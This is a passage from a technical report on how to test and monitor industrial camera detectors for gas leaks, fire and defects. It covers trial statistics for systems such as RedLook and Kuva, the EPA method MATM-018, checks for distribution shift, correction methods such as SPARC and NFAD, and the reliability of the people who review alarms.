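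Temperatures during the trial ranged from 11.7 to 34.4 °C, with a mean of 24.6 °C. EPA allows the system to operate down to −20 °C, but the trial did not test how well it detects leaks in frost. METEC's equipment also differs from a working plant's in that none of it is heated or pressurised, as Ilonze, Wang and colleagues (2024) note in *Methane Quantification Performance of the Quantitative Optical Gas Imaging (QOGI) System*. Hot equipment changes the background temperature, and gas cools as it escapes from high pressure. Either effect can make a plume easier or harder to see with an infrared camera, so it is unclear whether the trial overstates or understates how well the system would perform at a working plant.

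The trial was harder than normal service in one respect. A single camera alternated between the two equipment groups every two minutes, so it was pointed at the relevant group for only about half of each release, or seven to nine minutes. In service, EPA requires at least 15 minutes for each view. The longer view should help with steady leaks, but the camera could still miss a one-minute puff of gas while pointed elsewhere.

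### What the false alarms don't show

One of the 190 alarms analysed was false (0.5%). That share is low partly because the testers released gas over 200 times in 12 days. With fewer leaks and the same number of false alarms, it would be higher.

The number of false alarms per month matters more, and the trial gives only a rough estimate of it. On the generous assumption that the camera watched around the clock for all 12 days and that the whole time counts as quiet, one false alarm is equivalent to 2.5 a month. With only one event, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 0.06 to 14 a month. Any shorter watching time would raise these figures.

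Twenty such cameras at the hypothetical site would produce about 50 false alarms a month, with a range from about 1 to 280. If the site had one leak a month and the system detected it, about one alarm in 51 would be real, compared with 189 out of 190 in the trial.

### RedLook's results in France

At TADI, RedLook missed only one release, of 0.01 kilograms an hour, and detected releases as small as 0.02 kilograms an hour. The participants did not know the release rate, the location or whether any gas would flow in a given time slot. But they knew when each slot began and ended, which McManemin and colleagues warn could overstate detection.

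The larger problem is that 68 of the 71 slots contained gas. A device that reported a leak every time would have been right in 96% of the slots and missed no leaks. RedLook was right in 70 of 71, but almost all the evidence that it can tell gas from no gas comes from the three slots without gas.

RedLook raised no false alarms in those three slots. By the formula for quiet periods, its actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/3), or 63% per slot. So the French trial is good evidence that RedLook can detect gas, including very large releases that METEC didn't test, but it provides almost no evidence about false alarms.

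### Other gas cameras

Kuva Systems makes the GCI360, a camera that detects methane from the short-wave infrared sunlight the gas absorbs. Because it needs sunlight, it doesn't work at night and is less sensitive under thick cloud. EPA (2025) approved it for detecting leaks of 15 kilograms an hour, 15 times RedLook's threshold, from up to 100 metres away.

The evidence came from three blind trials. METEC's releases in 2021 reached only 6.4 kilograms an hour, less than half the approved size. A Stanford University trial in 2022 covered 0.037 to 2,800 kilograms an hour, but was designed around unlit flares and released gas from elevated points. Texas Tech University made 100 releases in 2024, all at 14.8 kilograms an hour with the camera 100 metres away.

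The Texas design directly tests the claim that matters for the approval, because every release is at the critical size and distance. It can't produce a detection curve, because it covers only one size. To show with 95% confidence that the probability of detection is above 90%, Kuva would have had to detect at least 96 of the 100 releases. If it had detected 90, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 83% to 94%. EPA found the data sufficient but didn't state in its approval letter or memo how many releases the camera detected.

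Kuva's full procedure also requires two detections before it produces an alert. A trained person checks every detection, and the camera screens the same view again the next day. If each screening independently had a 90% chance of detecting a leak, the chance that both would detect it is 81%. A leak that stopped overnight would produce no alert. A buyer should ask whether a stated probability of detection applies to one screening or to the whole procedure.

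METEC's larger programme provides limited evidence about cameras. Ilonze reports results for 16 continuous monitors that METEC tested from 2021 to 2023. Seven are "scanning/imaging" systems, a group that includes both infrared cameras and scanning lasers. The results are labelled with letters instead of names, so no result can be matched to SENSIA or Kuva, although both took part.

The seven systems did poorly, missing between 35.5% and 96.2% of the releases. Three missed more than 90%. Only one had a 90% size within the range of rates tested, at 4.0 kilograms an hour. That system, mentioned earlier, sent no false reports but missed 76% of the releases, most of which must have been well below that size.

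The tests differed too much to show that RedLook is 15 times as sensitive as the best system in the larger programme. Most systems in that programme used a single unit to monitor about 8,450 square metres for months, including at night and in bad weather. RedLook's camera monitored two groups of equipment for 12 days in June, and the analysis behind its 90% size used only conditions within its stated limits. Some of the difference may come from better technology, but the published results don't show how much.

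### From the test site to the plant

Ilonze expects METEC's results to be close to a best case. Any gas released at METEC counted as a leak to report, while a working site also has equipment that releases methane by design.

The leak size a system detects 90% of the time isn't enough to predict how it will perform at a real site. Ilonze compares the systems' 90% sizes with leaks measured in three field studies and concludes that even the most sensitive system, at 1.3 kilograms an hour, would detect fewer than 10% of them. But this treats 1.3 as a cut-off, when smaller leaks still have some chance of detection. Ilonze's own simulation applies that system's whole curve of detection probability by leak size to 456 emission sources from one of those studies, and the system detects 87%. That figure may be too high because it relies on the low end of the curve, where the estimate depends most on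 the choice of formula. Some of the system's detections may also have been luck, since 82.6% of its reports were false. Plant operators should apply the whole curve to their own leak sizes and treat the result as rough.

Direct comparisons between test sites and working sites are scarce. Cheptonui's ten-week field trial in Alberta could not establish the release size that any of its four systems would detect 90% of the time. An earlier trial at METEC established one for six of 13 systems, ranging from 0.5 to 6.7 kilograms an hour. But the Alberta systems detected releases faster, in an average of 4 to 14 minutes, compared with 1.4 to 40 hours for three systems in a later METEC trial. The trials used different systems and releases, so there is no standard discount for converting test-site figures into field ones.

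The safest course is to repeat the test on a smaller scale at the plant itself. Fasasi built an automated release rig for use at operating facilities. A few dozen blind releases from the equipment most likely to leak, close to the smallest leak size that matters, would show whether the vendor's curve is at least plausible there. Releasing flammable gas at a live plant needs the same safety controls as any hazardous work, and some locations will be too dangerous. For those, the plant has to rely on tests done in front of similar equipment elsewhere.

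### Flame and smoke cameras

Fire cameras usually go through product approval by a certification body instead of a trial like METEC's. The standards include ISO/TS 7240-29, an international specification for video fire detectors, and Class 3232 from FM Approvals, an American certification body. In a typical approval test for fire detectors, a laboratory lights standard fires at set distances and checks whether the detector responds within a time limit.

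Approval is worth having because it rules out products that can't detect an ordinary fire, and it usually covers the hardware too. But passing doesn't establish how often a detector will miss a fire. A detector that responds to all ten test fires could still miss up to 26% of similar ones, at 95% confidence. Laboratory tests also leave out plant conditions such as flares, drifting steam and low sun on a wet tank.

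Plant operators should ask for the test report as well as the certificate. They need to know which fuels the laboratory burned, how large and how far away the fires were, how quickly the camera responded and what sensitivity it was set to. If the installer later lowers the sensitivity to stop false alarms from welding, the approved result may no longer apply. Operators also need to know whether the approval covers flames, smoke or both, since a camera can detect one well and the other poorly.

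Tests on site can fill some of the gaps. With its fire service present, a plant can light a small pan of fuel at the far edge of each camera's view, by day and by night, without telling the operators when. Smoke is harder to stage because theatrical smoke is cooler than smoke from a fire and rises less, so a camera may detect one and miss the other.

To measure false alarms, the plant can run the cameras for several months while still relying on its existing fire detectors. Staff record every camera alarm and its cause, but no camera alarm starts an evacuation or a shutdown. If the invented site had no false fire alarms in three months, it could claim with 95% confidence that the rate was below about one a month under the conditions of those months. A plant that wants camera alarms to trigger an automatic shutdown would need a far lower rate. To show fewer than one false shutdown a year,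 it would have to run the cameras for three years without a false alarm, or require a second type of detector to detect the fire too before anything shuts down.

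## Checking the system while it is in service

Test results apply only while the system is unchanged and works in conditions similar to those of the test. Once it is in service, staff have to check that both are still true, usually without knowing whether the system has missed anything.

### Staying inside the operating envelope

The operating envelope is the set of conditions under which a developer claims the test results hold. For example, MATM-018, the method EPA approved for the RedLook gas camera, specifies both the envelope and what to do when conditions fall outside it.

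Under MATM-018, a plant screens its equipment every three or six months, depending on the site. Each camera view needs a total of 15 minutes, not necessarily consecutive, within the limits listed earlier, such as wind of 0.8 to 11 metres per second and no rain or snow. The software uses readings from a weather station or a local weather service to exclude any time outside the limits. Time without power or a data connection doesn't count either. If any view has less than 15 minutes of valid time after five days, people have to survey the whole site with a handheld camera.

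A camera on a motorised mount takes longer because it moves from view to view and stays two minutes at each. With ten views, it needs eight rounds to collect 15 minutes for every view, which takes about two hours and 40 minutes of suitable weather.

Under this method, time outside the camera's operating envelope does not count as inspection. Plants should apply the same rule to other kinds of camera, though the substitute check may have to start much sooner. A gas survey can wait five days, but if fog blocks a flame camera's view, heat detectors or a patrol have to take over within minutes.

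Monitoring that meets the envelope can still miss leaks. Fifteen minutes is a tiny part of the roughly 131,000 minutes in a quarter. The envelope also limits the air temperature but not the temperature difference between the gas and its background, so the 15 minutes for a view of a steel tank could fall around dusk, when a plume may not show.

MATM-018 also gives conflicting limits for the distance between camera and source. Its main text allows up to 50 metres with the 35-millimetre lens, while its appendix on siting allows 100 metres. At twice the distance, a plume covers about a quarter as many pixels. Users should ask SENSIA and EPA in writing which limit applies and with which lens. Until they have an answer, 50 metres is the safer limit. They should also ask how far the camera was from the releases in the METEC trial, since EPA's table of trial conditions gives the camera's height but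 not its distance.

The main text also contradicts the appendix on the time spent at each view, giving two minutes where the appendix gives 15. Suppose a valve leaks for one hour a day, at a time unrelated to the screening. A single 15-minute visit has about a 5% chance of coinciding with the leak. If eight short visits are spread over two hours and 20 minutes, the chance that at least one coincides with it is about 14%. The METEC trial used two-minute visits, so a user who plans longer ones should ask for evidence that they work as well.

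### Checking the equipment

MATM-018 lists checks for each part of the system. The table gives the main ones, with problems that each could miss.

| Part | Main checks | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Lens | Monthly inspection and cleaning; before each screening, a check for glare and lasting marks on the image | Dirt that builds up between checks |
| View | Before each screening, a comparison with the view at installation; during it, someone watches the live feed for obstructions | A vehicle that parks while nobody is looking |
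| Data flow | Automatic check 24 hours before screening; continuous checks that the software is running and recording | Good video in which the software fails to recognise gas |
| Alarm | Weekly verification; during screening, a check that detections produce alarms | A broken alarm, if there are no detections during the screening |

These checks can show that a clean picture reaches working software, but not that the software still detects a leak of 0.27 kilograms an hour, because none of them involves a routine release of gas. The maintenance schedule sets aside an hour a week to verify the alarm system but doesn't describe how. Operators should ask whether this tests the whole chain from gas to alarm or only the siren and the email.

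The checks also take 22 hours a week at the invented site, more than half of a full-time job. Checking records and events takes an hour for each of the 20 cameras, and the alarm check and the software's self-diagnosis take an hour each for the whole site. Watching 20 live feeds for up to five days is hardly realistic either. Software could do most of the watching by comparing each view with a stored picture and alerting a person when something large has changed.

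### Noticing a shift without labelled events

A plant rarely has enough confirmed leaks or defects to calculate a detection rate from normal operation, but it can compare recent anomaly scores with a baseline from a period when the system was known to work.

A common method is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For every possible score, it calculates the share of recent scores and the share of baseline scores that lie below it, then reports the largest gap between the two shares. If normal scores at the invented site rose by one standard deviation, the largest gap would be about 38 percentage points, and about 13 independent images would be enough to distinguish it from chance. A rise of a tenth of a standard deviation produces a gap of only 4 points, which takes about 1,200 independent images to detect. Collecting that many would take 20 hours at one image a minute, and longer in practice because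 consecutive frames are so alike. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) also reports that larger groups of images generally made shifts easier to detect but took longer to collect.

The baseline should stay fixed. If ageing lights at the invented site raised scores by a tenth of a standard deviation each month, comparing each month with the one before would never show a gap of more than about 4 points. Comparing with the original baseline would show a gap of 38 points after ten months. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026), which isn't about industrial cameras, uses a frozen baseline for this reason. Outdoors, though, January scores will differ from a July baseline every year, so a site needs a separate baseline for each season and probably for day and night.

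The comparison produces false warnings of its own. A daily test that wrongly reports a shift 5% of the time gives, on average, one false warning a day across 20 cameras. Lowering that rate to 0.1% reduces the false warnings to one every 50 days, but the test then needs about 2,400 images instead of 1,200 to detect the smaller shift.

Scores from normal images can't reveal a change that affects only the scores of images with leaks. In the earlier example, fog cut the detection rate from 97% to 46% but didn't change the scores of normal images. Tracking each camera's brightness, contrast and sharpness would probably reveal the fog. The software can also compare recent feature vectors with stored ones, which may detect changes that don't affect the scores.

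Even when such a comparison finds a real change, the change may be harmless, as *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a review of monitoring methods, points out. An earlier review, *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), also warns that detected shifts may not affect overall performance. For example, a newly painted tank could change the image a lot without making leaks harder to see.

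*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) distinguishes a change in the inputs from a change in what the inputs mean. If a plant decommissions a vent that used to release gas by design, a plume from it will look the same as before but will now be a leak. No statistic calculated from the images can show this, so the plant has to send its records of process changes to whoever runs the cameras.

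Researchers are trying to detect only the shifts that make a model worse. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) presents D3M, a monitor mathematically guaranteed to flag such shifts under certain assumptions about the shift and the correct labels. A plant without labels can't easily check those assumptions. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) uses a second model to predict the missing labels, which shortens the time to a warning. Its image experiment added digital noise to small pictures of everyday objects. At a plant, fog might cause both models to make the same errors, and then the predicted labels would hide the problem.

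Counting alarms is simpler. The invented site's 29 false alarms a day average about 1.4 per camera. If they occurred independently, a camera somewhere on the site would produce seven or more in a day by chance only about once every two months, so staff should check any camera that reaches seven. The camera with the dirty lens, which produced about 26 a day, would stand out at once. Counting alarms by hour would also reveal causes such as low sun, which might trigger the same camera at the same time every morning.

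Too few alarms can also be a sign of a problem. A camera has no alarms on about a quarter of days, so one such day is no cause for concern. The chance of five in a row is less than one in 1,000, so a run that long may mean that the lens has fogged over or that someone has masked too much of the view. Alarm counts can't show whether leaks have become harder to detect while everything else looks normal.

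Only repeated staged events measure detection directly. If the detection rate at the invented site had fallen to 46%, the system would have about a 95% chance of missing at least one of four staged leaks. Detecting a smaller fall, from 97% to 82%, with the same probability would take 16 leaks. Over 16 leaks, a system still working at 97% would have about a 39% chance of missing at least one, so a single miss doesn't prove a fault, but it is a reason to repeat the test and look for a cause. As in the original test, the releases should be close to the smallest leak that matters. The results apply only to conditions on the days of the test.

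### Correcting for a shift

When these checks find a shift, staff should first look for a physical cause. Cleaning a lens or tightening a mount is better than adjusting the software to handle blur. Software corrections make more sense for changes that nobody can remove, such as the season or the angle of the sun.

SPARC, the correction method that Han and colleagues present, uses two to eight images that were taken under the new conditions and that people have verified as normal. For each position in the image, it averages the feature vectors and finds the directions in which they differ from the average. It treats these differences as harmless variation and removes them from every new image. It corrects the stored training vectors in the same way, so that the detector doesn't compare corrected vectors with uncorrected ones.

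For example, suppose two normal images have the vectors (1, 0) and (3, 0) at one position. Their average is (2, 0), and they differ only in the first number, so SPARC resets the first number to 2 in every new image:

- A normal patch in brighter light, at (5, 0), becomes (2, 0) and no longer stands out.
- A defect at (4, 3) becomes (2, 3), which is still 3 away from the average.
- A defect at (6, 0) becomes (2, 0) and disappears.

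Real feature vectors have hundreds of numbers or more, and eight images define at most seven directions to remove, so most of each vector is unchanged. But a defect can still vanish if it resembles the variation between the normal images.

SPARC also fails to remove anything that all the calibration images share. The replacement lamp in the earlier example added (1, 1) to every vector. If people took all eight images under that lamp, every image would contain the same shift, so SPARC would remove nothing and the false alarms would continue. The plant would instead need to rebuild the detector's memory from new normal images.

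With eight calibration images, SPARC raised PatchCore's AUROC from 68.7% to 83.6% on MVTec AD 2, but only from 64.1% to 66.3% on AeBAD-S. Another detector, SubspaceAD, gained much more on AeBAD-S, from 73.6% to 88.1%, so a plant can't assume that a gain with one detector will carry over to its own. On VisA, where the researchers had engineered no shift, AnomalyDINO fell from 95.3% to 93.7% and PatchCore from 94.3% to 93.9%. These losses are small, but they are a reason to leave the correction off until a shift occurs.

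The gain on MVTec AD 2 may be larger than a plant would see. The dataset repeats its scenes in different light, so a calibration image can show the same physical objects as a test image. When Han and colleagues removed these overlaps, the gains shrank but stayed positive for most of the detectors that SPARC affects. The extra images alone don't explain the gain, because subtracting the average vector at each position, using the same eight images, lowered AUROC by 6.6 points across eight detector set-ups and four datasets, while SPARC raised it by 4.6.

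Any such correction changes the scores, so the plant has to set the threshold again. Eight images are far too few for that, because by the rule given earlier, the lowest false-positive rate the plant could guarantee with them is one in nine. The images used for the correction are also unsuitable because SPARC removes all the differences between them, so each comes out identical to the average. A threshold set on their scores would be much too low for new images, which keep most of their variation.

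*NFAD* (Cao, Nghiem and colleagues, 2026) needs no images from the new conditions. It makes copies of the normal training images with altered brightness, contrast, colour and background, then subtracts each original's features from its copy's to measure how these changes shift them. It finds the 32 main directions of shift, out of 768, and removes them when scoring a new image. On AeBAD-S, its AUROC was 91.0%, compared with 86.7% without the correction. It did best with changed backgrounds (95.6%) and worst with changed viewpoints (86.0%), which the altered copies don't imitate. The copies don't imitate rain or snow either.

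Removing these directions also removes part of the signal from defects. On AeBAD-S, the 32 directions contained about 42% of the signal energy from both defective and normal patches. Because both signals shrink by about the same proportion, the contrast between them remains. This helps explain why the ranking of images can improve even though the correction doesn't distinguish defects from changes in light.

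ShiftSplit-AD, which Muhamath tested, processes each new image separately. It splits the image's differences from the stored normal patches into a broad pattern shared by many patches and a remainder concentrated in a few, and scores only the remainder. On noisy bottle images, it lowered the false-alarm rate from 100% back to 5% at the threshold set on clean images, but Muhamath had used those bottles to develop the method. On AeBAD-S, the overall AUROC rose, but the AUROC for breakdown defects fell from 88.9% to 78.0%, probably because the method removed part of the defect along with the shift. Muhamath advises against using it by default.

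| Correction | Images needed from the new conditions | AUROC on AeBAD-S, before and after | AUROC with no engineered shift, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPARC with PatchCore | 2 to 8 verified-normal images (8 here) | 64.1%, 66.3% | 94.3%, 93.9% (VisA) |
| NFAD | None | 86.7%, 91.0% | 98.3%, 99.0% (MVTec AD) |
| ShiftSplit-AD | None | 67.8%, 72.9% | 98.9%, 91.3% (four MVTec AD products) |

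The underlying detectors differ, so the table doesn't show which correction is best. NFAD looks the safest of the three where nothing has shifted. All of these results come from photographs of products and parts, so they don't show that any correction works on gas plumes or outdoor scenes.

### When the "normal" images contain a fault

Recalibrating a detector on recent images can make it miss a fault that grows slowly. Suppose that corrosion on a pipe moves a patch's feature vector by 0.3 a month, and that the alarm threshold is 1. If the memory keeps only the original normal images, the patch scores 1.2 after four months and raises an alarm. If staff add each month's images to the memory as normal, the nearest stored vector is never more than about 0.3 away, and the corrosion can grow until the pipe fails without raising an alarm.

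A slow gas leak can go undetected in the same way. Unrepaired leaks tend to continue, so a leak in one calibration image is probably in all of them, even if people collect the images over several weeks.

Han and colleagues tested SPARC with defects in some of its eight calibration images. With three defective images, it still raised the average AUROC by 4.4 points, and with four, by 1.3 points. They suggest that a production line with few defects might use its first few images without checking them, at least for deciding whether an item is defective. That seems reasonable for separate items, because if 1% are defective, eight random items have about a 92% chance of all being good.

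The result doesn't apply to a fixed camera that always views the same equipment, because a single leak could appear in all eight images. If corrosion looks the same in all eight, SPARC doesn't remove it, and the detector can still find it by comparison with the original training images. But if a plume drifts, the images differ where the gas is, and SPARC may remove those differences as harmless variation. The detector could then stop detecting gas at that spot.

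The normal images used to update a detector should be confirmed by a check that doesn't depend on the detector, since a leak it missed would have raised no alarm. For a gas camera, the best time to collect them is just after a handheld survey and any repairs. For corrosion, an inspector should confirm the condition of the pipe, and on a production line the images should show items that have passed a separate inspection. The plant should also keep the original normal images permanently and run the updated detector on recordings of known faults. If a known fault's score has dropped below the alarm threshold, the update has gone wrong.

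### What updates do to earlier abilities

An update can also make a detector worse at what it learned before. Marcjan, Wilk-Kołodziejczyk and Corizzo (2026) measured this in *InCLAD*. They trained nine detectors only on normal images of one product or component after another, and after each update tested them on everything learned so far.

The detectors' average AUROC was 58.8%, not much better than guessing, when they learned only from the newest component, and 73.7% when they also kept some images or stored features from earlier components. Later updates lowered AUROC on earlier components by an average of 8.8 points in the first case and 2.7 in the second. When the detectors kept earlier images or features, their average AUROC also depended on the order of the components, at 76.4% with the easiest first and 70.8% with the hardest first.

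For PatchCore, Marcjan and colleagues kept a separate memory for each component and scored each image against the closest memory. This reduces forgetting, but a wrong part could pass if it looks normal for a different product. Operators usually know which product a line is making, so they can select the right memory themselves.

These experiments tested changes of product rather than season, but a system retrained only on snowy images would probably do badly when the snow melts. To prevent this, a site can keep a separate memory for each season or keep images from the whole year. Even the better average of 73.7% is too low for an unattended alarm, so neither safeguard makes it safe to skip testing after an update.

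### Approving an update and testing again

The person who proposes an update shouldn't be the one who approves it. Operators see every false alarm but few of the misses, so they may underestimate how many more anomalies the system will miss at a higher threshold. The vendor can supply evidence, but it has an interest in the result. Whoever is responsible for the hazard should approve the update, for example the process safety engineer for gas and fire or the quality manager for a production line.

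Before approving the update, that person needs to know why it is necessary, whether someone has looked for a physical cause, and who verified the normal images and how. They should also see the false-alarm and detection rates of the old and new versions on the same recordings, and make sure that staff can restore the old version quickly.

MATM-018 helps with this comparison by requiring the system to keep video from valid observation periods for at least five years. The system stores both raw and compressed video, but the RedLook software can't reprocess the compressed files, so the plant should make sure it has the raw files for every confirmed leak. Recordings alone aren't a sufficient test, because the only leaks known to be in them are those that someone found. Staged events can reveal a kind of leak that both versions of the software miss, which comparing their results on the recordings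 would not.

The table suggests a minimum retest after common changes.

| Change | Minimum retest |
|---|---|
| Lens cleaned, camera not moved | Compare the view with the baseline |
| Camera moved or replaced, or new lens | Check distance, view and masks; collect new normal images; repeat staged events in each affected view |
| New detector version, threshold, persistence rule or correction | Replay known events and quiet periods, then repeat staged events |
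| New equipment in view, or a new product | Check the line of sight or collect normal images of the product, then stage events with the new equipment or product |
| New season or other untested condition | Measure the false-alarm rate and stage events in that condition |
| No known change | Stage a few events at a fixed interval, such as monthly |

A few staged events are enough to catch a serious failure. To claim again that the system detects more than 90% of leaks of a given size, the plant would have to repeat the full test, with at least 29 releases and no misses.

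Software updates need particular attention because people at the site can't see them. MATM-018 requires several checks to be repeated after any hardware change but lists no such requirement for software changes. It describes the detection algorithms as locked, meaning that their principles don't change from one deployment to another. A user should ask whether SENSIA may retrain the software under the same approval, and should insist on notice before any new version is put into use.

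Some changes can't wait for a full review. If fog sets off more alarms than the control room can handle, the shift supervisor may have to raise a threshold at once. The system should then restore the old threshold automatically, for example at the end of the shift, unless the person responsible for the hazard approves an extension.

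## Having people verify alarms and looking for what was missed

When a camera raises an alarm, someone usually watches the video before anyone responds. Reviewers can dismiss most of the false alarms this way, but they also dismiss some real ones.

At the invented site, the detector catches 97.2% of leaks and raises 29 false alarms a day. Suppose a reviewer confirms 95% of the real alarms and 5% of the false ones. That leaves about 1.4 false alarms a day (29 × 5%), and the detector and reviewer together catch 92% of leaks (97.2% × 95%).

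The plant could also cut false alarms to 1.4 a day by raising the threshold from 3.09 to about 3.89, but the detector would then catch only 87% of leaks. Review works better in this example because a person can use information that the score doesn't contain, such as a permit for welding in that corner of the site. Even so, with one leak a month, only about one in 48 confirmed alarms is real, compared with one in 890 alarms before review.

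A reviewer who sees only alarms can't find a leak that didn't raise one. Lowering the threshold to 2.33 would let the detector catch 99.6% of leaks, but the same reviewer would have 288 false alarms a day to check, and the share of leaks both detected and confirmed would rise only to just under 95%. No threshold can raise that share above 95%, because the reviewer confirms only 95% of the real leaks that raise alarms.

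The calculation assumes that the reviewer judges every alarm equally well. In practice, a reviewer is most likely to dismiss faint plumes that barely pass the threshold. A plant that tests its reviewers on obvious leaks will therefore overestimate how many leaks the whole system catches.

### How well surveyors find gas leaks

Some of the best evidence on people looking for gas with infrared cameras comes from METEC, the test site in Colorado. *Detection Limits of Optical Gas Imaging for Natural Gas Leak Detection* (Zimmerle, 2020) describes 488 tests that professional surveyors from 16 companies and eight regulators completed there over ten months. The surveyors used their own cameras and procedures and didn't know where gas was escaping. The table converts the flow rates to kilograms of methane.

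| Surveyors (13 in each group) | Surveys done before the study | Leaks found | Leak size found 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry, more experienced | 700 to 4,000 | 75% | 0.13 kg/h |
| Industry, less experienced | 25 to 200 | 45% | Not reached |
| Regulators' staff | 1 to 550 | 49% | 0.53 kg/h |

Even the best group needed a leak ten times as large as the 0.013 kilograms an hour reported in an earlier study. In that study, the camera stood on a tripod and pointed at known leak locations during one week of steady weather. The study tested whether a plume was visible, which is easier than finding one. It also used ordinary market gas, while most of the later tests used pure methane, which can be harder to see. The gap may therefore not be due entirely to the surveyors.

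These results matter for RedLook because its approved method sometimes falls back on a handheld survey. An experienced surveyor standing a few metres away seems to detect leaks smaller than 0.27 kilograms an hour, the size the camera system detects 90% of the time. A less experienced surveyor may do worse than the camera system. The uncertainty is large, with a range of 0.11 to 0.37 kilograms an hour for the best group. A plant should ask how many surveys its contractor's staff have done, as well as which camera they use.

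METEC's *OGI Efficacy* gives some reasons for the difference. Experienced surveyors rarely spent less than two minutes on a major piece of equipment, and they looked at components from several angles to get a better background. When less experienced surveyors took under two minutes, they found significantly fewer leaks. The background also made more difference to them. According to Zimmerle, they found 46% of small leaks against the sky and 29% against the ground, while experienced surveyors found 75% and 65%.

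Wind mattered less than many surveyors believed. In winds above 9 metres per second, the surveyors found 51% of leaks, about the same share as in lighter winds. Of the 39 surveyors, 17 named a wind speed above which they considered a survey unreliable, and their answers ranged from 4.5 to 16 metres per second. An earlier summary of the study, *The Performance of Optical Gas Imaging for Leak Detection* (2019), reported that detection fell as the wind rose, so the effect of wind isn't settled.

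False reports were rare except among novices. On leak-free sites, experienced surveyors reported a leak in one of 30 tests, and novices in one of five tests. These samples are small, but novices also reported extra leaks in 9 of 89 tests on sites that did have leaks.

The study may overstate how well surveyors find leaks. They knew there would be leaks and, as Zimmerle notes, competed to find them, so they may have been more attentive than on a normal working day. But gas at a working site often has a smell, which would help them. The percentages also apply more directly to handheld surveys than to alarm review, because searching a site on foot differs from judging a clip in which software has already marked a suspicious spot.

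### Evidence from other kinds of inspection

Research on factory inspection is closer to the reviewer's task. *Visual Inspection Reliability for Precision Manufactured Parts*, by Judi See of Sandia National Laboratories in the US, reports an experiment in which 82 inspectors checked 140 nuclear weapon parts for eight kinds of defect. They rejected 85% of the defective parts, but also 35% of the good ones. If its reviewer had the same rates, the invented site would catch 83% of leaks and still have 10 false alarms a day. The assumed rates of 95% and 5% are therefore generous, although gas alarms may be easier or harder to judge than machined parts.

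*The Role of Visual Inspection in the 21st Century*, a later panel paper by See, Drury and colleagues, gives typical error rates of 20% to 30% for inspection tasks of any complexity. It also reports that misses are usually much more common than false alarms, so the high scrap rate in the experiment was unusual.

People are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an early experiment in which people missed 7% of targets when 50% of images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. If the reviewer at the invented site also missed 30% of real alarms, the detector and the reviewer together would catch only 68% of leaks.

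*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people wanted much more evidence before reporting one (a standardised difference of 1.8, where researchers usually call 0.8 large), but their ability to tell targets from other things did not reliably change. In a detector's terms, the person's threshold rises while the AUROC stays the same.

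Professionals were no less prone to the effect than novices. Small studies reported larger effects than big ones, which may mean that journals favoured striking results and that the true effect is smaller than reported. But the shift was larger when targets were rarer, and only about 0.1% of alarms at the invented site are real, whereas most of the experiments had targets in 2% to 5% of images.

In all of these experiments, people had to search a whole picture, such as a display of letters, a medical scan or a baggage image. A mark on the image makes the search easier but may not remove the prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which people first picked the item most like a target and then decided whether it was one. The effect returned in the second decision, which is close to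 what an alarm reviewer does.

*Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on software security, summarises research that distinguishes over-reliance on automation from disuse, or relying on it too little, which false alarms often cause. Both could occur in the same control room. A reviewer who has dismissed hundreds of false alarms may dismiss a real one too, yet still take the absence of alarms as proof that nothing is leaking.

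Over-reliance on AI seems to grow when disagreeing with it takes more effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions for labelling data. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort, or when they had a favourable view of AI. A plant should expect people to confirm more false alarms if rejecting an alarm requires a written reason and confirming it takes one click, and to miss more leaks if confirming an alarm requires a phone call and a form.

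It is hard to judge how much plant operators over-trust cameras. *The Psychology of Learning from Machines* (2026), a paper on education, cites a finding that people were 26% more likely to decide wrongly when they followed mistaken AI advice. But *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found over-reliance and four that did not. Most of the nine used online workers or unfamiliar tasks, while the other four all had experts do work like their own. Trained operators at their own site may therefore over-trust a camera less than the laboratory results suggest.

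### Designing the review

*Sandia turns to lightweight AI to speed up ceramic inspections* (Buntz, 2026) describes a workflow that applies some of these lessons. Sandia makes ceramic components for nuclear weapons, and inspectors have spent up to an hour examining each part under a microscope. In the new workflow, software similar to PatchCore marks the unusual patches in each image. The inspector sees the raw image beside the marked one, with the highest anomaly scores first, and confirms, overrides or labels each finding. If neither the software nor the inspector can identify an anomaly, the part leaves the line for manual examination or engineering review.

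Sandia's goal is for the software to find more than 99% of defects. To show with 95% confidence that it does so for one kind of defect, Sandia would have to test it on about 299 parts with that defect, and the software would have to catch every one. Some kinds appear in only one part in 1,000 or fewer, so collecting 299 examples from production would take about 300,000 parts or more. Staff therefore make some defects themselves, for example by hitting a part with a hammer. This is sensible, but a hammer crack may be easier to see than a flaw that formed inside the material.

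The project's lead engineer says in Sandia National Laboratories' *AI's eyes to help with component inspections* that operators will catch any defect the AI misses, but they can do so only if they also inspect the unmarked areas. If the software found 99% of defects and inspectors independently found 80% of the rest, together they would find 99.8%, but fully inspecting every part would use up much of the time that Sandia hopes to save. Sorting the images by score helps an inspector reject a bad part quickly. When the part is good, an inspector who has seen ten harmless images may not look closely at the next thirty. A plant that copies this arrangement should decide how far down the list an inspector must go before passing a part.

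Showing the raw image beside the marked one is worth copying for gas and fire alarms too, because raw video makes an alarm easier to check. The mark helps people search, which See and colleagues identify as the step where they are least likely to succeed. But a red box around some steam can also make it look like a real anomaly. Evidence on such aids is mixed. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* argues that heatmaps help experts follow correct predictions and overrule wrong ones. *Trusting the Tool* cites some research in which explanations increased over-reliance, and other research in which they reduced it by making the answer easy to check.

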